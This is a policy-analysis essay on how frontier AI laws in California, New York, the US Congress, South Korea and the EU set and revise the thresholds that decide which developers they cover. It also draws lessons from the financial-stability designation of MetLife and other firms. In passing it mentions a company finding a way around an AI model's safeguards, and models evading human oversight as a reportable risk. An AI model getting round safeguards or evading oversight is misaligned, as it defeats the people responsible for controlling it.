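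Revenue is a poor measure of AI activity. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warned against using ordinary measures of company size because small firms can build influential models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, while the same measures capture large companies in other industries that are only exploring AI. SB 53 avoids the worst of this by first testing whether a company has trained a frontier model, so a supermarket chain that only buys chatbots is not covered, however high its revenue.

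Spending on AI is closer than revenue to what the laws are meant to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It includes a laboratory that has no customers, and it doesn't count a parent company's other sales. The developer also knows its budget in advance.

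Company accounts have no standard line for AI spending, so the law has to define one. Ball and Ramakrishnan's draft counts only spending on models trained on extensive and diverse data to do a wide range of intellectual tasks. The FRONTIER Act counts any amount attributable to AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", which on its face includes a carmaker's spending on self-driving software. The Act doesn't list the cost of running models for customers. A company that trains models and serves customers on the same chips would therefore have to split their cost between the two uses, with some freedom in how it did so.

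The period over which a law counts revenue and spending also affects how strict its thresholds are. The FRONTIER Act adds up both over the previous 36 months and repeats the calculation on the first day of each month. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It is "very large" if revenues were above $5 billion and AI spending was at least $10 billion. Averaged over the three years, the spending test for the large tier is about $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure. The revenue test is less than $17 million a year, compared with $500 million in California and New York.

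### Users

The number of users shows how many people and businesses depend on a model, which is useful if the worry is a failure that spreads through the economy. The EU AI Act includes it in Annex XIII, which lists the criteria the European Commission consults when deciding whether to designate a model below the compute threshold. A model counts as having a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

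Nobody knows how many outside users a model has until after its release, so this number cannot trigger duties during training, and it is zero for a model that the developer uses only internally. Developers of open-weight models may never know it, because other people can run the models privately. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that the websites hosting such models could report downloads and queries. Even an accurate count, however, would not distinguish a million people who ask for recipes from a million people whose job applications the model has screened.

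### Tested capability

Of these measures, capability is the closest to the danger itself. The EU AI Act's basic test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", and using more than 10^25 operations in training only creates a presumption that it does. The other Annex XIII criteria are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute (or the cost, time or energy of training), the types of input and output, results on benchmarks, and the number of registered end users. Caputo expected regulators to rely mainly on the compute figure in practice, because it gives an office with limited staff a clear cutoff.

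An outsider with access to a model can repeat a capability test, which is an advantage over compute thresholds. But results are available only after a model has been developed, experts disagree about which tests to trust, and a company that fears designation may prefer not to test its models.

California's SB 1047 shows how hard it is to draft a capability test. The version the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute "in 2024". According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, the second test was meant to keep the law current as training became more efficient. But Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass 10^26 operations was Grok-3, released in February 2025. Developers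 would have had to compare their models with a kind of model that, as far as the public record shows, nobody had released in 2024.

A moving definition keeps pace with the technology. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly requires a model to outperform every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. But under these definitions, a company's legal status depends on what its competitors release. If progress slowed, very few models would meet the Forum's definition, however dangerous they were. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that cruder proxies such as compute, revenue and spending are easier to administer and more predictable for companies, which helps explain why legislators prefer them.

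### Four developers under the same tests

Most laws and proposals combine several measures, and their scope depends heavily on whether the drafter joins them with "and" or "or". SB 1047 switched from "or" to "and". The May 2024 version covered any model that met either the compute test or the capability test, so the capability test widened the law. The final version dropped the capability test and required that training also cost more than $100 million. The cost requirement had no immediate effect, because a run of 10^26 operations already cost more than that, but it would have exempted more models as computing became cheaper.

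According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's latest proposal would cover a developer of very large models if either its annual revenue from AI exceeds $500 million or its annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act instead requires a developer to meet more than one threshold in both its higher tiers. South Korea leaves the compute figure to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations and adds conditions on how advanced and how risky the system is.

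Four imaginary developers show what difference the wording makes.

- Developer A is an established AI company. It has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, earns $20 billion a year from AI and has spent $30 billion on AI in 36 months.
- Developer B is a laboratory that lives on investors' money. It has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, earns $10 million a year and has spent $3 billion in 36 months, $1.5 billion of it last year.
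- Developer C specialises in efficient models. Its largest took 6 × 10^25 operations. It earns $700 million a year from AI and spent $1.2 billion on AI last year.
- Developer D is the AI unit of a retail group and has trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The group has revenue of $80 billion a year and has spent $900 million on AI in 36 months.

The table assumes that all four offer their models in New York, South Korea and the EU, that none plans a sharp change in spending, and that "very large" in Anthropic's proposal means above 10^26 operations.

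| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: above 10^25 operations | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| South Korea: 10^26 operations, plus conditions on technology and risk | Meets the compute test | Meets the compute test | Not covered | Meets the compute test |
| SB 53 and RAISE: above 10^26; heavier tier above $500 million annual revenue with affiliates | Heavier tier | Basic tier | Not covered | Heavier tier |
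| FRONTIER Act: above 10^26; two higher tiers by revenue and AI spending | Very large | Basic tier | Not covered | Basic tier |
| Anthropic: very large models, and over $500 million a year from AI or over $1 billion a year on AI research | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Only if it earns over $500 million from AI |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan: over $1 billion a year on advanced AI | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

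Developer B should worry legislators most. It has spent $3 billion and trained a larger model than D, yet neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act would require it to publish a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would not require B to have an annual audit either. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists both duties under the bill's large tier, and B is outside that tier only because its 36-month revenue of about $30 million is below the $50 million threshold.

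The $50 million revenue test doesn't seem to protect anyone who needs it. It exempts only developers that have spent $1 billion on AI but sell very little, and they can afford to write a framework. Even if B never had a customer, someone could steal its weights, or it could lose control of a model it uses internally. Congress could close this gap by deleting the revenue test from the large tier, and California could close its own by adding spending as an alternative to revenue.

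Developer D has the opposite problem. California puts it in the heavier tier because of its parent's revenue from furniture and food. The FRONTIER Act leaves it in the basic tier, but the group's AI spending is only $100 million below the threshold. If the group spent another $100 million on AI for its warehouse robots, D would become a large frontier developer without any change to its frontier model. Counting only revenue from AI, as Anthropic proposes, and only spending on general-purpose models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would stop unrelated business from determining D's tier.

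Leaving out B is the more serious error, because the public then learns much less about one of the more capable laboratories. Including D does little harm, since D has trained a frontier model and its parent can easily pay someone to write a framework. Including a company unnecessarily becomes a more serious error when the duties are expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that expert regulators could quickly exempt companies for which an audit would be excessive, although it warns that some imprecision is inevitable.

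Developer C meets the revenue test in SB 53 and both money tests for the FRONTIER Act's large tier, but neither law covers it because it has trained no model with more than 10^26 operations. If distillation or heavy use of inference has made C's models as capable as D's, the compute filter has failed. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test covers C because it ignores compute, but it would also cover a company that spent $1 billion on general models and never produced a dangerous one.

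On balance, the "or" test in Anthropic's proposal handles these four cases better than the "and" tests in the federal bill. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, but every test in the table would almost certainly cover it. C remains a problem. The EU's lower compute threshold catches C, but it also catches many more developers.

### Splitting a company to stay below the line

A threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A developer might stop a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, or leave disputed compute out of its total. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that regulators would respond by auditing training practices in detail, which would take up scarce staff at both regulators and developers without making anyone safer.

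A company could avoid a revenue or spending threshold by splitting its researchers, chips and sales among separate subsidiaries, so that none of them crosses the line alone. To prevent this, SB 53, RAISE and the FRONTIER Act count the revenue of affiliates, and the federal bill also counts their spending. The federal bill's long measurement period also makes it harder to stay under the threshold by delaying a large purchase until January.

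Where a statute has no such rule, courts and regulators can use older methods, and Ball and Ramakrishnan list four. Courts can disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners when the owners abuse it ("piercing the corporate veil"). Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies. Labour law's integrated enterprise test treats businesses as one employer if they share things such as management and ownership, and banking regulators have tests for common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect these methods to work unusually well for frontier AI because so few companies are involved that a sham would be obvious.

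Two firms could also try to stay under the threshold by splitting the training, with one pretraining a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and the other fine-tuning it with 3 × 10^25. The FRONTIER Act seems to prevent this because it adds the original run to the later work, so the second firm would have a frontier model of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. But the same wording could also cover a start-up that downloads an open model already above 10^26 and makes a trivial adjustment to it. The final version of SB 1047 addressed this problem by covering a fine-tuned version of a covered model only if the fine-tuning itself used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, but the FRONTIER Act has no such minimum.

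The bill's definition of an affiliate also needs repair. It covers an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", is controlled through one, or is under common control through one. Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns its AI subsidiary directly, which is a common arrangement. The omission is probably a drafting mistake, but a company facing penalties of up to $1 million a day would have a strong reason to rely on it.

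The bill also doesn't define control. One of the world's richest technology companies might supply most of a laboratory's money and chips while holding a minority of its shares. If that doesn't count as control, the company's revenue is left out of the calculation, and a laboratory like B can stay in the basic tier.

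## Making, contesting and ending a designation

When a legislature sets a self-executing threshold, as California's did, each company determines for itself whether it meets the threshold. Alternatively, a regulator can examine a particular company or model and officially declare that the law covers it.

Self-executing thresholds work quickly. A developer knows how much compute it plans to use before any official does, so its duties can begin on the first day of training. No official makes a decision that the developer could challenge. Its lawyers can predict whether it will be covered, although outsiders may not find out until the company publishes something. The drawback is that a compute threshold alone cannot separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

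An official can consider more than a single number, and customers and other agencies can see from a published decision which companies have the duties. But officials need time and evidence, and any delay helps the company, which doesn't have the duties until they decide. A self-executing threshold binds companies even if the regulator does nothing, which is a strong reason to prefer it when the agency is new or short of staff.

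A discretionary power to designate developers also needs criteria. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, worldwide. According to *Check Before Launch*, a paper by the think tank Third Way, officials acted after another company told them it had found a way around the model's safeguards, without systematically comparing Fable with other models. Third Way wants a formal system of mandatory testing, so it has a reason to stress how improvised the decision was. The directive restricted one model and created no legal category, but a power to designate without criteria would invite similar decisions.

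### The EU procedure

The EU uses both methods. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, a general-purpose model enters the systemic-risk category automatically if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The Commission can also place a model in the category by deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

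Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. On a literal reading, a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations would also qualify automatically if it matched the most advanced models. Few providers are likely to report that a model below the threshold meets this test.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, a provider must first notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. Developer C, the imaginary specialist in efficient models, used 6 × 10^25 operations to train its largest model. On 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the training run would pass the 10^25 threshold after about three days and finish after about 17. C knew from its plans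 that the run would pass the threshold, so the two weeks probably began before training did. If they began only when the run passed the threshold, the deadline would fall just before training ended. C must also count the compute it used to generate synthetic data, which Recital 111 expressly includes.

With its notification, C may submit arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on C. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it must reject them, and the model stays in the category. Commission guidelines from July 2025 tie the argument to the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A provider whose model turned out mediocre because it used its compute badly might have a good case.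 A provider that relied on its safeguards would probably have a weaker case, because safeguards don't change what the underlying model can do.

This arrangement has an advantage over a pure capability trigger, which gives companies a reason not to test. Here a company is in the category unless it shows otherwise, so it needs test results to get out. However, Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not suspend the provider's duties in the meantime.

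If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model, the Commission can designate the model once it learns of it. It can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting by July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Commission could also learn of unnotified models through the complaints tool, whistleblower tool and reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models, all of which it has launched.

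To make this kind of designation, the Commission considers the criteria in Annex XIII, which range from the number of parameters to the number of users. Under the text in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, the Commission can infer training compute from the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training, so a provider can't block a decision by withholding its own figure. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment and mentions further factors, such as the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Because there is no formula, the Commission can fit its decision to the model, but the provider will find the result hard to predict. The power covers only general-purpose models, so the Commission could not designate a specialised biology model, however dangerous.

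The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can request a reassessment six months after the decision. The request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Claims that the original decision was wrong go to the EU courts.

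The right to reassessment applies only to models that the Commission designated under Annex XIII. If a model was classified through the compute presumption, Article 52 only lets its developer submit arguments with the notification. Developer C's model might be unremarkable by 2029, but C would have no express right to reassessment and would have to rely on the Commission raising the threshold.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. On 29 August its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set, sent to more than 30 companies, covered training data and copyright. The other covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos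 von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported in October.

Mondaq's account gives no number of notifications and mentions no designation, contested classification or published list. A complete list could be long, since Epoch AI counted 33 models at or above 10^25 operations by mid-2025. The safety requests do suggest that the automatic route is working in some form. The Act's duties on model evaluation and security apply only to models with systemic risk, so the AI Office seems to consider some recipients' models already in that category, without a separate decision on each.

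### Registering developers and models

When a law applies automatically to companies that cross a threshold, the government may not know which companies have concluded that it covers them. Registration requires those companies to identify themselves.

New York's RAISE Act prohibits a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with the state's Department of Financial Services. Registration was due to begin in November 2026, shortly before the rest of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Gluck, the statement covers the company's names and addresses, three points of contact and its main owners. For a privately held company, that means everyone who has held at least 5% in the past five years. The company must renew the statement every two years and whenever ownership changes or the information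 changes materially. Universities are exempt to the extent that they do academic research.

The FRONTIER Act would create a federal registry with nearly the same contents as New York's, but developers would have to renew their statements every year. The fine for operating without a current statement would be $10,000 a day, compared with $1,000 in New York. Under both, the regulator publishes a list of the large developers that have filed.

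Such a list makes it harder for a company to keep quiet about its status, because a rival or journalist can ask why a well-known laboratory is missing. But it contains only companies that consider themselves large frontier developers. Developer B, the investor-funded laboratory with little revenue, would be on neither list. The statements also identify a company's owners but give no information about its models.

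*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023) proposed a registry to collect the missing information. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who was also an independent adviser to OpenAI, wrote it with Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, and O'Reilly, a technology publisher. Developers would confidentially tell the government each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not have to hand over the model itself or meet any safety standard. The registration threshold would start slightly above GPT-4, then the most capable model.

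The case for this registry is that governments know little about frontier models beyond what companies choose to disclose. Regulators can buy a car and crash-test it, and many inventions have patents that explain how they work. But the most advanced AI models are trade secrets, and academic laboratories can't afford to reproduce them. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, therefore sets the threshold at the point where the government's knowledge ends. She doesn't claim that danger begins there. She hopes the registry's staff would become the core of any future regulator. Until then, they could compare all the developers' disclosures, which no single company can do.

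Hadfield would also make commercial buyers check that a model is registered, as employers must check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country. Software might do this each time a customer's program calls the model. Unregistered developers, including foreign ones that American officials could not easily reach, would then lose their customers. If one company disclosed a dangerous capability that others had not yet tested for, the government could quickly stop a model's commercial use by suspending its registration.

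However, a laboratory that used its best model only internally would have no buyers for it and could stay outside this registry. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the proposal that Hadfield co-wrote, also requires registration before public deployment. New York and the FRONTIER Act are stricter, because a large developer must file before it can continue developing a frontier model.

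The power to suspend also makes a disclosure scheme more like a licence. Hadfield would allow suspension for "significant enough risks", and a statute would have to define those risks and give the company a hearing. Otherwise the result could look much like the Fable directive. A legislature could adopt the disclosure requirements without this power, and the government would still learn considerably more from them than from another list of shareholders.

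### Designation by the Commerce Department

Unlike New York and the FRONTIER Act, the AI Incident Reporting Act would have an official decide who belongs in the category. Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed it in June 2026. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would consult developers and outside experts, then issue regulations that set thresholds and designate the models and developers that meet them.

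The bill requires the Secretary to give particular weight to whether a model can do, or poses a significant risk of doing, the things that developers would have to report, such as evading human oversight or helping people build biological weapons. But developers owe reports only on models that the Secretary has already designated, so for the first designations the department would need evidence from elsewhere, such as its own tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

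It is also unclear how the department would keep up with new models. If it had to amend the regulations to add each one, a model might be out of date before the amendment took effect. The department could avoid this by designating in advance every model that meets a stated threshold, but then the scheme would work much like a self-executing threshold set by officials.

The bill provides for a hearing before the Secretary imposes a fine, but it has no procedure for contesting or ending a designation. A developer would have to rely on general administrative law, which lets it comment on draft regulations, challenge them in court, or petition the department to change them. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act have no equivalent of the EU's rebuttal either. A developer above 10^26 operations can dispute how the operations were counted, but it cannot avoid coverage by proving that its model is harmless.

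Having no rebuttal procedure seems acceptable when the duties are modest. A developer would need to run serious risk tests to prove its model harmless, and publishing a report on the results would then cost little more. A rebuttal procedure is more useful when the duties are expensive, as with the outside audits in the federal bill.

### Changing the thresholds

A fixed numerical threshold can become outdated, as happened with American export controls on supercomputers. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the controls defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations per second it could perform. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts that ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the metric itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.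 A regulator may therefore need the power to change the metric as well as the threshold.

| Law or bill | Who can change the thresholds | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, by delegated act | The compute threshold in either direction, the benchmarks and indicators, and the Annex XIII criteria |
| California SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology | Any definition |
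| FRONTIER Act | A Commerce Department under secretary, by regulation | The amounts of compute, revenue and spending, upwards only |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | The Commerce Secretary, by regulation | Any threshold, including the type of measure |

A delegated act is a rule that the Commission makes under the AI Act and that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The Commission must use this power to update the thresholds when they no longer reflect the state of the art. California's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. New York lets its regulator make rules to implement the RAISE Act, but the regulator might not be able to change the 10^26 figure, because agencies generally cannot override a definition in a statute.

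The compute threshold should rise over time as chips get cheaper, so that the law doesn't spread to ordinary models. But better training methods let developers build dangerous models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold or use a different measure.

The FRONTIER Act's criteria address both problems, but the under secretary can only raise the thresholds, not lower them. The under secretary must set each threshold to include developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances usually justify a lower threshold. At least every two years, the under secretary must review the thresholds, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the reasons.

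A change would also be slow. The bill requires notice and comment, the usual process in which an agency publishes a proposal, considers public responses and issues a final rule. This takes from several months to several years, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, and White House review can add several more months for important rules. The bill would then delay a new threshold until at least 180 days after the final rule. If the rulemaking took a year, the whole change would take about 18 months. At the growth rate Epoch AI projected, the largest training run would grow about tenfold in that time.

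The 180-day delay is odd, because companies normally need time to prepare for new duties, but raising a threshold can only remove duties. Companies would stay under the law for six months after officials had decided it shouldn't cover them. The delay would make more sense if Congress also let officials lower the thresholds.

Congress can speed up an agency's rulemaking by shortening the comment period or setting a deadline for the final rule. Agencies can also skip steps for "good cause". The Commerce Department waived a 30-day waiting period this way in October 2023, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. To guard against agency inaction, California's vetoed SB 1047 would have kept its original compute threshold in force until the responsible agency adopted a new one.

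### What Congress can leave to an agency

Federal courts have made it riskier for Congress to leave a definition vague and expect an agency to complete it. Until 2024, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of certain ambiguous statutes. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts now decide for themselves what the statute means and adopt the agency's view only if they find it persuasive.

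*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* uses electric motors to show how courts' treatment of agency definitions has changed. In 2010 the Energy Department defined a "small electric motor" as one with between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today a court might instead choose the definition it thought more faithful to the statute. A law that covered "frontier models" but neither set a numerical threshold nor clearly allowed an agency to set one would be open to a similar lawsuit.

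After *Loper Bright*, Congress can still explicitly tell an agency to define a term. Both federal bills do this, so the decision poses little threat to their basic design. The FRONTIER Act's provision for raising thresholds refers to lettered subsections of section 2, but that section has only numbered paragraphs. A court would probably see what the drafters meant, but Congress should still correct this small error.

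The major questions doctrine is a different obstacle. It requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first used the name in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, when it struck down a rule on power plant emissions.

Suppose a licensing law let the Commerce Department define and update the "technical conditions" for a frontier model, and the department used a compute threshold for ten years. Then developers found a way to build very capable systems with little compute, and the department added a capability test to cover them. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that a sceptical court might find the general wording too weak to support such an expansion. Such a ruling would limit the department's ability to adapt the definition after a major change in the technology.

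The AI Incident Reporting Act is less open to this challenge because it expressly authorises "capability or other thresholds". The duties it imposes are also fairly light, which makes it harder to argue that designation is a question of great national significance. If Congress later used the same category to decide who may release a model, it would be wise to give the department more precise instructions. A separate rule, the nondelegation doctrine, requires Congress to provide a guiding principle when it delegates power to an agency. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935.

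Congress could avoid most of these problems by putting a starting number in the statute, expressly letting an agency change the number or replace the measure, and listing factors for the agency to consider. Biden's 2023 order similarly used 10^26 operations as a placeholder until the Commerce Department set its own conditions. The drawback is that unelected officials would have more control over which companies the law covers. These federal doctrines do not govern state agencies, whose powers depend on state law.

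### Leaving the category

Legislators have paid less attention to how a designation ends. Under the American laws, a company can leave the heavier tier automatically when its revenue or spending falls. California and New York use annual revenue, while the FRONTIER Act uses the preceding 36 months, so a company leaves that Act's heavier tier more slowly.

Suppose a developer spends $600 million on AI in 2027, $500 million in 2028 and $100 million in every later year, in equal monthly amounts, and its revenue stays above the federal minimum. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would remain a large frontier developer until 1 June 2030, when its spending over the previous 36 months would be about $992 million. Its duty to follow a published safety framework would then end, even if millions of people still used a model it trained in 2028.

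Developers cannot leave the basic tier this way. The bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, with no time limit. A company that had stopped all AI work would keep the status until officials raised the compute threshold above the compute used to train its largest model. This does little harm, since a company without models has almost nothing to report.

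The definition leaves a more serious gap when a developer sells a frontier model to another company. The seller would still be a frontier developer because it had trained the model, but on a literal reading the buyer would not become one unless it trained the model further. The bill's drafters expected such sales, since a large developer must renew its disclosure statement when ownership of a frontier model changes. They could close the gap by extending the definition to anyone who acquires a frontier model.

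Authorities could also end a designation once they understand the model well enough. American chemicals law works partly in this way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances already manufactured in the United States, and stricter rules apply to any substance that isn't on it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* suggests that a model could similarly leave the frontier category as regulators became familiar with its capabilities and risks. Officials would need a procedure for deciding when they knew enough, and companies would have a good reason to help them learn about their models.

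A well-understood model can still be dangerous. Once regulators know exactly how a model could help someone build a biological weapon, they may learn little from further reports on that ability, but the developer still needs to protect the weights from theft. It would therefore make sense for some duties to end earlier than others. The FRONTIER Act instead removes the whole framework requirement, including its provisions on protecting weights, as soon as a developer's spending falls below the threshold.

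## What happened when banks and online platforms were designated

The laws on frontier AI are too new to show how companies behave after several years of designation, but insurers, banks and online platforms have been subject to designation for longer. Some sued, some sold businesses or changed their products to escape designation, and regulators rewrote their criteria when governments changed. The comparison with AI is limited because auditors check a bank's assets and online platforms can count their visitors, while there is no agreed way to measure dangerous capability.

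### How MetLife won in court

During the financial crisis of 2008, trouble at the insurer American International Group (AIG) and other non-banks spread through the financial system. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of regulators led by the Treasury Secretary. FSOC can designate a non-bank financial company as systemically important if two-thirds of its voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, agree. The Federal Reserve then supervises the company, which must meet stricter rules on matters such as capital and liquidity.

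A non-bank is eligible for this category if at least 85% of its revenue or assets is financial. FSOC must then find that "material financial distress" at the company, or the nature and scale of its activities, could threaten the country's financial stability. Congress set no single numerical cutoff for that finding, but listed ten factors for FSOC to consider, including the company's debts, its reliance on short-term funding and how closely other agencies already regulate it.

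Under guidance from 2012, FSOC began by applying the same numerical tests to many companies. It then studied a smaller group using mainly public and regulatory information. A company learned it was under consideration only when FSOC selected it for an in-depth evaluation. It could then submit evidence and ask for a hearing. According to *Risk Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, an account by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, FSOC designated four companies: AIG, General Electric, Prudential and MetLife. The General Electric designation covered its finance arm.

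FSOC notified MetLife, an insurer, in July 2013 that it was being considered for designation. MetLife met FSOC's staff 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages. FSOC designated the company in December 2014 by nine votes to one, and MetLife sued. On 30 March 2016, federal district judge Rosemary Collyer (2016) rescinded the designation as "arbitrary and capricious" in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*.

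Collyer's main reason was that FSOC had departed from its own guidance, which grouped the statutory factors into six categories. Three were for assessing how much damage a company's distress might do (size, interconnectedness and the difficulty of replacing its services), and three were for assessing how vulnerable it was to distress (debt, liquidity and existing regulation). When FSOC designated MetLife, it used all six to assess the damage and assumed that the company would be in distress. She held that an agency may change its approach if it admits the change and gives good reasons, but FSOC insisted that nothing had changed.

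FSOC had also defined a threat as something that would inflict significant damage on the broader economy. In MetLife's case it added up what other firms had at stake, such as $30.6 billion in one kind of security, but did not estimate how much they would lose or how the losses would hurt the economy. It also refused to subtract $48.7 billion for collateral.

Collyer's last ground was that FSOC had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. FSOC thought Dodd-Frank did not require this, but Collyer held that it did, relying on a 2015 Supreme Court decision about power plants. She noted that FSOC had never answered MetLife's argument that billions of dollars in new costs could make the company more vulnerable. Nobody could have calculated those costs precisely, because the Federal Reserve had not yet written specific standards for MetLife.

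The ruling on cost is the most debatable part of the decision. Dodd-Frank tells FSOC to consider other "risk-related" factors that it thinks appropriate, and it takes a fairly long argument to count a company's compliance costs as one. The government appealed, as National Law Review reported, but the Trump administration and MetLife agreed to drop the case in January 2018, so no higher court settled the matter.

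FSOC lost even though it had audited accounts and took 17 months. An AI regulator that had to prove, company by company, that a developer could cause a catastrophe would have much weaker evidence. Legislators who want officials to designate developers should therefore say in the statute whether the regulator must estimate the probability of a disaster and whether it must weigh costs. They should also settle the duties before anyone makes a designation. The AI Incident Reporting Act does this by setting out in its text what a designated developer would have to report.

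### How the other three left

Dodd-Frank requires FSOC to review each designation at least once a year. In June 2016, FSOC ended the designation of General Electric's finance arm because the business had cut its assets by more than half and relied much less on short-term funding. General Electric had announced in April 2015 that it would sell most of the business. Designation was probably only one reason for the sale, because the finance arm had caused General Electric serious trouble in 2008 and investors wanted a simpler company.

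AIG had been selling businesses since the government rescued it in 2008. In 2015 the investor Carl Icahn urged it to split into three companies, partly to escape designation, but its managers refused. FSOC removed AIG's designation in September 2017 by six votes to three.

Prudential did not sue, and its assets grew from about $710 billion at the end of 2012 to about $830 billion at the end of 2017. FSOC still removed its designation in October 2018, after concluding that a rapid sale of Prudential's assets would do less damage than FSOC had previously thought.

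Even MetLife restructured. In January 2016, more than two months before the court ruled on its designation, it announced plans to separate a large part of its American retail business. It said designation threatened to put that business at a competitive disadvantage. The new company, Brighthouse Financial, became independent in 2017.

General Electric's exit from designation is the best result in this group, because the changes that ended its designation also reduced the danger it posed to others. An AI law might not have the same effect, since a developer that left a stricter tier by cutting its spending would still have its old models.

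FSOC's criteria have also changed with the presidency. Its 2019 guidance, from Trump's first term, made designation a last resort. FSOC replaced that guidance in 2023, under Biden. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) describes a proposal of 25 March 2026 to restore most of the 2019 guidance. Under the proposal, FSOC would first try to address a risky activity across the whole industry. It would designate a company only if that failed, and only after weighing the costs and benefits and the company's likelihood of financial distress. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) noted that the requirements to weigh costs and benefits and the likelihood of distress follow Collyer's ruling.

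The proposal also includes an "off-ramp", according to ABA Banking Journal (2026), in which FSOC would tell a company or its regulators how to address a potential threat and give them time to do it. This could work for an AI developer with poor security, because the developer can fix that. It would work less well if the problem was what a model could do, especially if the developer had already published the weights.

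FSOC has not designated any non-bank since MetLife in 2014, under presidents of either party. A discretionary power can easily fall out of use, which is another reason for an AI law to set a threshold that applies automatically.

### The threshold for banks

Under Dodd-Frank, Congress automatically placed bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter rules, without a vote by the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC). Regional banks complained of being treated like Wall Street firms, and in 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve kept the power to apply stricter rules to banks with more than $100 billion.

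At least one bank, New York Community Bancorp, deliberately held its assets just below the $50 billion threshold for several years, and it told investors that it was managing its size with the threshold in mind. An AI developer could likewise stop training a model just below a compute threshold. That model may be as capable as one above the threshold, whereas a bank that limits its assets does stay smaller.

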